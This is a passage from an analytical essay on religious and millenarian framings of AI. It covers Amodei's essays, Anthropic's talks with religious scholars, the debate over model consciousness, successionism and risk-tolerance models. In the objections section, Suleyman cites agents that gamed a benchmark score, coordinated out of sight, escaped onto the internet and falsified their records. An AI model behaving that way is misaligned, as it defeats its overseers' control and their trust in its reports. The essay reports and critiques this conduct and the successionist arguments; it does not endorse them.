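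Amodei's language is not always sober either. He calls the future he hopes for "a thing of transcendent beauty", and says that writing about it felt like giving form to music that had echoed in his head for years. In the later essay, he writes that humanity is entering an inevitable "rite of passage", and that whether we survive depends partly on "our spirit and our soul". Quartz describes this warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

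Amodei does fairly well on the tests for a sincere forecaster. When an interviewer asked in January 2026 whether he still expected Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027, he said he did not think this would turn out to be "that far off", according to A Letter a Day. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a real cost, but he presents the pledge as a response to inequality, so it is evidence of what he believes about the economy. His public support for regulation has been less costly than it looks. People told him it would hurt Anthropic, but by his own account the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year he kept it up.

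Altman has made a related complaint about his own industry. In April 2026, the night after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman (2026) wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". By the ring he meant the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, not AGI itself. His solution was for nobody to have the ring. This is odd coming from a leading contender to control AGI, but it is close to Amodei's point about prophets, that trouble starts when people think that they in particular must bring the future about.

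### Amodei's essays against Cohn's marks

Cohn's five marks of millenarian salvation can be compared with what Amodei wrote. Because the marks describe a hope, in his fearful essay they apply to both the ordeal and the "hugely better world" he expects after it.

| Mark | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *The Adolescence of Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes. Billions leave poverty, and perhaps half the health benefits reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. | Yes. Humanity passes or fails the test as a species. |
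| Earthly | Yes. He expects cures, growth and better government, and thinks mind uploading will probably take longer. | Yes. The dangers are rogue AI, terrorism, tyranny and unemployment. |
| Imminent | Mostly. Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, with the benefits over the next five to ten years. | Yes. It could be one to two years away, and very probably comes within a few. |
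| Total | Not quite. "It won't be a perfect world", some cancers may persist, and he has no clear answer about work. | Partly. He contrasts a beautiful society with "slavery and destruction", but many of his risks fall short of either. |
| Miraculous | No. Intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and experiments, data and physical laws all limit it. | No. The remedies include better training, transparency laws and export controls on chips. |

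Both essays clearly have the first two marks and largely have the third. Neither has the last, and Amodei spends several pages of the optimistic essay explaining why. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, the version of the singularity most like a miracle.

Together, the essays tell a more traditional story than either does alone, with a time of trial followed by a golden age. The golden age is conditional, though. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, which makes him both progressive and avertive in Wessinger's and Wojcik's terms. But he treats the technology's arrival as fixed. He writes that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, and that stopping it is "fundamentally untenable". His reason is competition between companies and countries rather than destiny,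 so evidence that rivals could agree to stop ought to change his mind.

### After the "AGI era" began

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of the AGI era. This is the opposite of the failed prophecies Festinger studied, because OpenAI is announcing that the predicted event has arrived.

The announcement was more careful than it sounds, because an era can begin before the thing it is named after has fully arrived. When reporters asked Brockman whether this could be the model that heralds AGI, he answered tentatively, "I think it might be about this model."

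Religious groups have also announced that the awaited event has already happened. Jehovah's Witnesses teach that Christ has been invisibly present since 1914. Outsiders have no way to check this, whereas they can check what Astra does. OpenAI's own figures from that week don't clearly meet the labour-based definition of AGI in its charter, even for its own research. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. People still set the research priorities and did nearly all of the high-level planning.

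The economist Tyler Cowen had already suggested why such an arrival would be hard to date. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind that July, Cowen (2026) accepted that very powerful AI was coming but doubted that AGI was a well-defined concept, because he saw "a continuum rather than a discrete point". On that view, Brockman's threshold for AGI was arbitrary, and a company could set one wherever it liked, including at a product release.

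In June 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, although people still died of disease and robots did not yet walk the streets. He thought the singularity would feel ordinary as it happened: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." This is a sensible description of how people get used to technology, but it also makes the prophecy very hard to refute, because an ordinary-looking world is what he predicted. His specific predictions can still fail, such as his forecast that 2027 may bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

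Attention then moved quickly to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. Three days after the release, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay and a companion piece on the subject. The programmer Simon Willison joked that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and added, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison 2026). Self-improvement has been the central step in the argument since Good's paper of 1965, so OpenAI did not invent it to replace a disappointing AGI, though a cynic would say that a company raising money always needs something just ahead to promise.

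The mood also did not fit the arrival of a religious millennium. That week, Altman predicted that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and Pachocki said he hoped slowdowns would become commonplace.

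## Why did Anthropic consult religious scholars, and why did rivals object?

Amodei objects to thinking about AI in religious terms, yet his company, Anthropic, has spent much of the past year in private talks with clergy and theologians. It wanted their advice on making Claude, its family of AI models, behave well, and it wanted them to take seriously the idea that Claude might be conscious. People at rival companies objected in September and October 2026, and Altman complained about attempts to ascribe "religious force" to AI models.

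The dispute conflates three things: being uncertain whether a model is conscious, borrowing moral teaching from religions, and deferring to a model as an authority. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### The meetings

The fullest account of the consultations is Elizabeth Dias's New York Times article *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (29 September 2026). She interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers, including Catholics, Jews, Sikhs and evangelicals. She also interviewed Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who started the effort. Some of the main people involved spoke under their own names, so this account is better sourced than the story of the burning effigy at OpenAI.

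Olah, who leads the team that studies what happens inside Claude, grew up among evangelicals in Toronto and has since left Christianity. In autumn 2025 he began contacting thinkers from different faiths, and Anthropic then hosted dozens of them. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, and the company insisted on keeping key parts of many conversations confidential. Dias reports that Anthropic wanted to raise the possibility of AI consciousness and to learn how to apply centuries of moral wisdom to the models quickly. By April Olah was privately telling people that AI might help somebody make bioweapons within 12 to 18 months. He reasoned that the world would be safer if the models themselves chose to be good.

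One night that month, after a day of talks, Anthropic took some guests to a San Francisco restaurant. Olah sat next to Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi from Israel and former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. Olah had spent the day arguing that models can display humanlike behaviour, including expressions that resemble anger or love. Over dinner Navon concluded that the staff believed much more than that: "They're relating to it like a conscious being." He thought they gave Claude a moral status equal to a person's, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake.

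Navon was well qualified to notice this, but he was interpreting a dinner conversation. Anthropic says publicly that it does not know whether Claude has moral status, and its staff disagree among themselves. According to a participant quoted by Beliefnet (2026), some staff at a March meeting with Christian leaders were open to the idea that they owed Claude a moral duty, while others did not find this idea helpful. The participant added that some senior staff became visibly emotional about how things had gone so far and how they might go.

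Many guests told Dias that they had arrived sceptical about AI feelings and left ready to take the question seriously. A few left convinced, while others remained uneasy. According to the Cosmos Institute, Meghan Sullivan of Notre Dame would not have called Anthropic a company that cared about religious ethics a year earlier, but its questions struck her as genuine. One question was whether a model facing shutdown is a tool about to go silent or a creature facing death. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said some of the Christians had wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. His own explanation, in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, was that the company had realised its power was outstripping its "in-house wisdom".

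Another participant, Cootsona, told the magazine that staff had said these questions were too big for them to answer on their own. A first-hand account from AI and Faith, the organisation Cootsona runs, includes almost the same remark, so the two accounts may not be independent.

After Dias's report appeared, the theologian David Decosimo complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max". The Catholic commentator Christopher Hale (2026), in *NYT*, quotes this and adds that luxury hotels and tasting menus can be intoxicating for scholars on ordinary salaries. The confidentiality is probably the bigger problem. The guests' changes of mind are weak evidence about Claude because they heard the case for AI consciousness from the company that makes the AI, and those who had signed could not consult an outside expert about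 its unpublished findings.

### Moral formation and the "Soul Doc"

Anthropic says it consulted religious scholars about how to shape a model's character. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published on 19 May 2026, describes the company's talks with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about "moral formation", the process by which someone acquires a good character. A model picks up ways of speaking, reasoning and choosing from the human writing it learns from. Its developers then reinforce some of these and discourage others, so they shape its character whether they mean to or not. They have to decide which traits they want and how to make those traits hold up under pressure, such as from a user who wants flattery. Religious communities have worked on the human version of this problem for a very long time. Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any one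 tradition's worldview.

The talks have produced at least one experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character told Anthropic that a mentor can act as an external conscience, someone to turn to under pressure to betray one's values. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They do not yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from pausing to think.

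Claude's constitution, which staff nicknamed the "Soul Doc", sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The public learned of it by accident. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got a newly released Claude model to recite a long description of its values it had learned in training, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the document was real, and the company published a full version in January 2026. Two of the document's fifteen outside reviewers were Catholic clergy.

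*Claude's Constitution* is less mystical than its nickname suggests. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in unforeseen situations and narrow training can have broad effects. For example, training Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the user, might lead it to conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user. They use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts.

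None of this requires Claude to be conscious, and Olah treats Claude's character and whether it is conscious as separate questions. He compares making a model to bringing a fictional character to life. A novelist can make a character honest without supposing that the character feels anything. Claude's character matters more than that of someone in a novel because, as Olah says, these characters now have jobs.

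Anthropic's post of 19 May covers only one of the two purposes that Dias reported. The other concerned consciousness, which the post doesn't mention. Olah raised it in public six days later, in front of the Pope.

### The encyclical

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of papal teaching. In paragraph 99, which Hale quotes, Leo writes that so-called artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences", do not feel joy or pain, and have neither a body nor a moral conscience.

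The Vatican had invited Anthropic to the launch because the company seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny asked Amodei, who declined, and Olah went instead. Days before the launch, Olah saw an advance copy. Its firm stance against machine consciousness alarmed him so much that he suggested Anthropic withdraw, according to the Times report excerpted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. Anthropic still attended, and in Rome Olah and his team lobbied the Pope's advisers to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously.

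Olah was much milder in public. Most of *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026) is about subjects other than the nature of AI models. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, so the world needs critics who are free of those pressures. He asked the Church to think about how the global poor would share in AI's gains and what human flourishing would look like alongside AI. He then turned to the models themselves and said that his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A state that functionally mirrors fear affects the model's behaviour somewhat as fear affects ours, but this doesn't establish whether the model feels anything. Olah didn't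 claim to know either, saying "I don't know what that means."

Hale thinks Olah's description of models as "made from us, from our words" echoes the Incarnation, though he acknowledges that Olah may not have intended this. The phrase also literally describes how developers train a language model. Hale also objects that no billionaire gets to edit Church doctrine. But the passage in Catholic Culture describes an attempt to persuade the Pope's advisers, not a request to change the text.

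Olah's concern seems sincere. He pressed it harder in private than in public, and he was willing to give up a place beside the Pope over it. The episode also counts against the idea that Anthropic was submitting to religious authority. The company had asked the Church for moral wisdom, but Olah argued with the Church when he thought its answer about machines was wrong.

### The objections

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had objected two weeks before the Times report. Dastin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* that Suleyman shares Anthropic's concern with managing AI safely but thinks the company's treatment of consciousness makes AI more dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) says flatly that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

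His best argument is that the evidence is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes its moral status as deeply uncertain. Claude then expresses uncertainty about its moral status, and people take this as a sign that it may have an inner life. He is right that Claude's statements are very weak evidence, but denials from a model trained to deny consciousness would be just as weak. Olah also relies on what his team finds inside the models. That evidence may not be much better, since a network that has learned from millions of descriptions of grief could well have an internal state corresponding to grief without feeling any.

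Suleyman also thinks consciousness is very likely biological. It probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and language models have no body to regulate. He concedes that the science is not settled, which is in tension with his certainty that no AI is conscious now.

The objection most relevant to safety is Suleyman's fear that a system trained to think it may have rights will act as if it were entitled to them and may be impossible to control. He cites an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, coordinated through their own message board, broke out onto the live internet and falsified records of what they had done. He asks readers to imagine such agents also believing that their creators had unfairly imprisoned them. The worry is reasonable, but his example shows that agents can behave this way in pursuit of a test score, without believing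 they have rights.

In Anthropic's constitution, however, Askell and colleagues write that they want Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical principles, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. They explain that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without anyone noticing, and people need to be able to correct it. They also admit that Claude does not always behave as they intend.

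Altman posted his objection on 3 October, four days after the Times report. He wrote that he was troubled that some people "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI, which he considered a real danger to safety. He did not name Anthropic, but Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, reads the post as a veiled criticism of the company. Jon Barron, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was disturbed that fellow researchers kept trying to raise the moral standing of "checkpoints and harnesses" (saved copies of a model and the software that runs around it). He hoped everyone else on "Team Meatbag" would focus on helping actual humans.

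Barron's objection is about moral status, and Altman's is mainly about authority. An animal can have moral status without anyone asking it for guidance, so the two objections support each other less than they seem to.

In the Associated Press's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an anthropologist raised a different problem, which is that using religion to teach AI morality can favour some traditions and distort others. Anthropic partly addresses this by aiming to draw on many traditions, but it still chooses whom to invite and what to take from them. Altman's alternative has a similar problem. He said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and an average of several religions may be unrecognisable to believers in any of them.

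All three critics work for Anthropic's competitors, and Altman and Amodei are former colleagues who have fallen out over many other things. Rivalry may explain the tone and timing of Altman's post, but it does not show that he is wrong. Companies that sell the work of AI models also benefit if those models have no interests of their own. Anthropic would benefit too, which makes its openness on the question somewhat more credible. But a model that seems to have a rich inner life may attract customers, and Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission.

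TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported in December that Suleyman had repeated his criticism on a podcast.

### Which part is quasi-religious?

Being unsure whether Claude is conscious is an ordinary position in the philosophy of mind, not a religious one, and the most prominent religious leader in this story rejects that uncertainty. The question becomes theological only when someone asks whether a model could be a child of God, as people did at the meeting Sullivan attended.

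Borrowing moral teaching from religions is not quasi-religious either, just as a hospital does not become a church by asking a chaplain to join its ethics committee. The nearest thing to a ritual is an idea that Berkowitz takes from the Times report. Olah considered having models make something like a Catholic confession, to admit mistakes and to shape their later behavior. This borrows the form of a sacrament, but without God or absolution it is a way to get a model to report its errors.

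Altman has a point that deferring to a model as a moral authority would be quasi-religious. Levandowski expected something like this when he planned a church for a machine that would one day be in charge. But there is little sign of such deference at Anthropic. The company lists "several Claude models" among the constitution's contributors. In February 2026 it held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, and then gave it a blog because it had asked to go on sharing its thoughts. These are odd ways to treat software, and they make sense only if its preferences might matter. Still, Anthropic consulted the models without deferring to them, and it wants people to keep the power to stop and correct them.

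The surrender of human judgement that worries Altman can happen without anyone revering the model. Every company that sells AI agents, including OpenAI, asks customers to let a model make some decisions for them, and a customer who thinks of the model as a tool can still let it decide too much.

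## Do some AI developers want AI to replace humanity?

A few people in AI think that it should eventually take over from humanity, and that this would be acceptable or even good. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, named this view successionism.

AI taking over can mean that people survive but are no longer in control, or that they die out. Many people who could accept the first would reject the second, and successionists don't always say which they mean.

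Successionists also differ in how much they claim. Some only forecast that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does, as do many people who fear that outcome. Levandowski's "Transition" to machines in charge was a forecast of this kind. Others say that replacement is permissible if the AIs that succeed humanity are worthy, and the most radical say that people have a duty to bring it about. Successionists often begin by forecasting replacement and end up approving of it, so the step from forecast to approval is worth checking.

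### Moravec's children and Sutton's four steps

Moravec, the roboticist who imagined moving minds into machines, supplied the favourite metaphor, that of machines as our offspring. People inherit from their ancestors through both genes and culture, and culture changes much faster. He argued in *Mind Children* that once machines can think, they can carry on the culture without the genes. He described a future in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change". This didn't upset him, because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit, 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement before they faded away.

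The metaphor of AI as humanity's child is less reassuring than it sounds. Children usually inherit after their parents die of causes unrelated to them, and they share their parents' evolved emotions, which a machine may not have.

Richard Sutton makes the case for inevitability more carefully. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in the field, for work on reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by trial and error. He gave Patel an argument in four steps:

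- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The conclusion is that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. The first step is meant to rule out an agreement to stop developing AI. But countries with no common government did agree to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although AI is worth much more to them than those chemicals were. The last step is also doubtful, because the most intelligent people do not run most countries. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it has between humans and other apes, but what AI did with that advantage would depend on its goals and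 on what its developers had let it control.

Even if all four steps are right, succession could still be terrible, and Sutton accepts that some versions would be bad. His optimism comes instead from his view that the universe is moving from dust to stars, then to life, and now to designed things. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people could understand a mind they had designed, and change it. He thinks we should be proud to start this stage, and that we can choose whether to see the machines as offspring or as strangers. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and wanted people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Present models are a poor example of designed minds, though, because developers train them and understand rather little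 of what happens inside.

Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, since Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everybody shares, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because people can't refuse a change that will happen whatever they want.

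Sutton was blunter when David A. Price asked him, for an essay on what Price called the "cheerful apocalyptics", whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also compared wanting to control AI to wanting an off-button for a child. The title of Landymore's article on the essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates Sutton's answer, which was not secret and did not quite express a hope.

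### A worthy successor, or a duty to the universe

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has tried to describe a good replacement for humanity. His "worthy successor" has "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than humanity as a whole. He told technology podcast hosts Sutner and Ajao that humanity would probably fade out not long after AGI arrived. He doubted people would have much control over this, but hoped to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

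Faggella's approval is therefore conditional, and an unworthy successor would presumably be a disaster. But by using the word "subsequently" in his definition, he assumes that moral value follows from capability. A machine could be extremely capable and very hard to destroy, yet give us no reason to care what happened to it.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, comes closest to making replacement a duty. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. In a passage Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues that matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, that the universe therefore favours futures with more of this, and that e/acc should help it along. This doesn't follow. The universe may favour all sorts of things that we have no reason to want. (If it favours them exponentially, as Verdon says, it should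 also be able to manage without a movement on social media.)

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence. It is unusual for a believer to apply the religious label, which usually comes from critics. Verdon also wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken literally, this expresses indifference to whether humans survive, not a wish to be rid of them.

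### Page, Musk and the "digital god"

The most powerful person with a reputation for successionism is Larry Page, who co-founded Google and is still one of its controlling shareholders. The reputation comes mainly from Elon Musk. According to Musk, when he told Page at a party that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct, Page replied that this would just be the next stage of evolution and accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who favours their own species without good reason.

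Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument to 2013 and Vox dates it to 2015, though Musk and Page may have argued more than once. Musk has good reasons to tell the story, since it explains why he co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google and he used it in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Page does not seem to have given his own version in public.

The physicist Max Tegmark offers some support for this account in *Life 3.0* (2017), where he recalls hearing the two men argue at a party, with Page using the same insult. Tegmark is not entirely neutral, because Musk had given $10 million to an institute Tegmark co-founded. But he describes Page's view sympathetically, as the belief that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and will almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. That view makes Page an optimist about AI but doesn't show that he wanted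 people to die.

The evidence that Page spoke of a "digital god" is weaker. In 2023 Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will", as soon as possible. The words "if you will" suggest that the phrase was Musk's own.

### The New York symposium

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel of Vox attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. She reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy.

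Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, possibly the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch now carrying it. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, dissented. He wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish, and said this was still an option. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

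The guests also disagreed with each other. Some were transhumanists who wanted to preserve some version of humanity, while others wanted descendants that were no longer human. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" nobody surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them.

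The researcher's remark is the clearest evidence in Samuel's report that a developer at a major company accepts human extinction, but it is a single anonymous remark made over cocktails. His consolation is also strange, in the way it would be strange to tell an ancient Sumerian that the survival of Sumerian writing made up for dying.

### Does it matter who inherits?

The main argument for successionism is that intelligence or consciousness matters morally, not species. Successionists argue that AI could one day have far more of whichever quality matters, so a future belonging to AI could be better than a human one, and that preferring humans would be a prejudice like racism.

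Established ethical theories could support the idea that an AI might count for more than a person. Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* explains that classical utilitarians base moral standing on the capacity for pleasure and pain, so a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much greater weight. Followers of Kant base it on sophisticated rational capacities, which a machine might also have to a greater degree.

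But this argument supports including AIs, not removing people. Faggella has written of a being "above man as man is above rodents". Most people think humans matter more than mice, but few conclude that mice should go extinct. To argue from superiority to replacement, a successionist must also claim that there isn't room for both, or that every resource should go to whoever can create the most value with it. The second claim is much more controversial than opposition to speciesism, and would also justify replacing unhappy people with happier ones.

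The heirs might also feel nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a civilisation of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If consciousness is as rare and precious as Faggella thinks, this possibility should make him more cautious, because it would be a mistake to let humanity end before checking that its successors are conscious. The British cosmologist Martin Rees at least makes consciousness a condition. His interview on Faggella's podcast is titled *If they're conscious, we should step aside*. Nobody currently knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

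Conscious heirs could still have terrible values. Faggella can reply that such heirs wouldn't be worthy, but then his argument doesn't support building the ones that companies are likely to produce. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable, then behave as if they had shown that the likely kinds are good.

Kulveit also raises the problem of consent, arguing that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. This argument is decisive against sudden succession, but less effective against a slow version in which people freely have fewer children over many generations and come to regard AIs as their heirs. No generation has ever had a veto over its descendants, so it is unclear who would be wronged. Kulveit answers that people could become much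 wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making a choice they can't reverse.

Finally, people may be entitled to prefer their own kind. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans, and argues from attachment instead. It compares preferring humanity to preferring one's family over strangers with similar traits. In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and superior aliens who decided that the universe would be better without us. He thought a human who sided with them would be making a mistake about loyalty, not showing admirable impartiality.

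Successionists will say that racists also appeal to loyalty. But racists deny fair treatment to people who already exist, while declining to build humanity's replacement wrongs nobody, because the replacement doesn't exist. This reply works well now but would become weaker if developers built AIs that had moral status. People would then have obligations to those AIs, though it wouldn't follow that they had to hand over the planet to them.

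### Is successionism a way to feel better?

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly asks why it might spread. He hypothesizes that it relieves distress. Many people who build AI know the argument that they might lose control of it, but they build it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. AI progress is also sad because it threatens to make human achievements obsolete and conflicts with the old assumption that technology makes life better. In his view, successionism resolves all of this by letting builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, working towards a good future.

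The idea can serve this purpose without anyone having designed it to do so. People recombine ideas already in circulation, such as guilt about the environment, opposition to prejudice, and the belief that progress is inevitable. The combinations that reduce discomfort are more likely to catch on. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread milder versions, such as talk of partnership between humans and AI.

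The hypothesis doesn't explain the earliest cases well. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when hardly anyone had reason to feel guilty about being close to AGI. It may better explain why the view is spreading than where it came from. Simpler explanations are also possible. People who already like the idea of machine successors may choose to work on AI, and some enthusiasts may never have felt the distress.

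A commenter on the post objected that someone could write much the same about AI safety, and that it is bad form to offer psychological explanations for opponents' views before answering them. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several examples. The objection is fair. Dismissing a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, whether that origin is psychological or religious. But a hypothesis about why people believe something can still be true, and this one makes predictions.

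Kulveit says the pressure should be stronger when AGI is nearer and among people socially closer to it. If he is right, successionism should be more common at leading AI companies than among comparable researchers elsewhere, and should grow as AGI seems nearer. A single survey could not separate this effect from self-selection, so researchers would need to follow the same people over several years. If the hypothesis is correct, developers would first become distressed about risk, then adopt successionism, and then feel better. Researchers could go further by giving some worried developers another way to relieve the discomfort, such as moving to safety work, and checking whether they found successionism less attractive. Nobody seems to have done any of these studies.

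### How common is it?

There seems to be no good survey of successionism among staff at AI companies. Critch recalls that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction said that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% said it would be good. His figures come from memory, and the people he talked to were not a random sample. The view is also taboo, so some people may have kept it to themselves.

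Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view", but some of her evidence is about the speed of AI development, not about replacing humanity. She notes that Altman told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is a boast about speed. She also notes that the investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but his manifesto says that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is nearly the opposite of successionism. Attending the symposium is not an endorsement either, since Carson attended.

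A reasonable guess is that at most about one developer in ten thinks it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and that far fewer see it as a duty. Predicting that AI will end up in charge, without approving of it, is probably much more common. Kulveit also calls successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity is acceptable or good, one of the less common ways to resolve the tension between building AI and worrying about it. A worried developer can more easily say that the risk is small, or that it's better if the good guys build it first.

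Even a small share of developers who want AI to replace humanity could matter. The writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs become "load-bearing" for decisions that affect everyone, according to Qureshi's summary of her interview. But a researcher who is comfortable with human extinction usually can't release a model alone, so executives' views matter more.

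No head of a leading AI company openly advocates replacing humanity. Amodei wants people to keep control, and Musk describes himself as defending humanity in his quarrel with Page. Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also argued against making AI humanity's successor on Faggella's own podcast, in an episode that Faggella titled *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*.

Altman said on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". This is a clear disavowal if he meant replacing the species, but people in his industry more often talk about replacing workers. In a 2017 blog post about the future of the species, "The Merge", he guessed that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then dwindle into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with the machines. He preferred the merge, which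 would change humanity rather than replace it with AI.

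## How could belief in a coming transformation justify extreme risk?

Most AI developers do not seem to want AI to replace humanity. But someone who wants humanity to survive may still accept a high chance of extinction if the possible benefits are large enough or the alternative is bad enough. Economists and philosophers have modeled this reasoning, mostly without mentioning religion. Their models show where a millenarian belief would affect it.

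### Building now or never

Suppose there are only two choices: build superintelligence now, or never build it. Call the value of life without it S and the value of life after a success U. Extinction has a value of zero and a probability of p. Building then has an expected value of (1 − p)U, so it beats never building when

(1 − p)U > S

This is true whenever p is below 1 − S/U, which is the break-even risk.

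We can measure S and U in years of remaining life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If success raised this to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. At 1,000 years, it would be 96%. The break-even risk can be alarming even without immortality. If people lived to about 150, as Amodei predicts, the average person, who is about 30, would have another 120 years, and the break-even risk would be 67%.

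Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the same model. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years and a break-even risk of 97%. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He rejects the common comparison between building AGI and playing Russian roulette.

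The formula treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40 years. Few people would agree, and Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds some risk aversion to his later models, using a typical value from health economics. In a choice between 40 years and 1,400, this would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

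### The option to wait

Instead of never building it, companies could build the same thing later, when they know how to do it more safely. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut p from 30% to 15%, and that 1% of the people now alive would die in each of those years. Acting now yields 0.70U. After ten years about 90% of people are still alive, so waiting yields 0.90 × 0.85U, or about 0.77U. Waiting also gives the average person about nine and a half years of ordinary life in the meantime, so it is clearly better.

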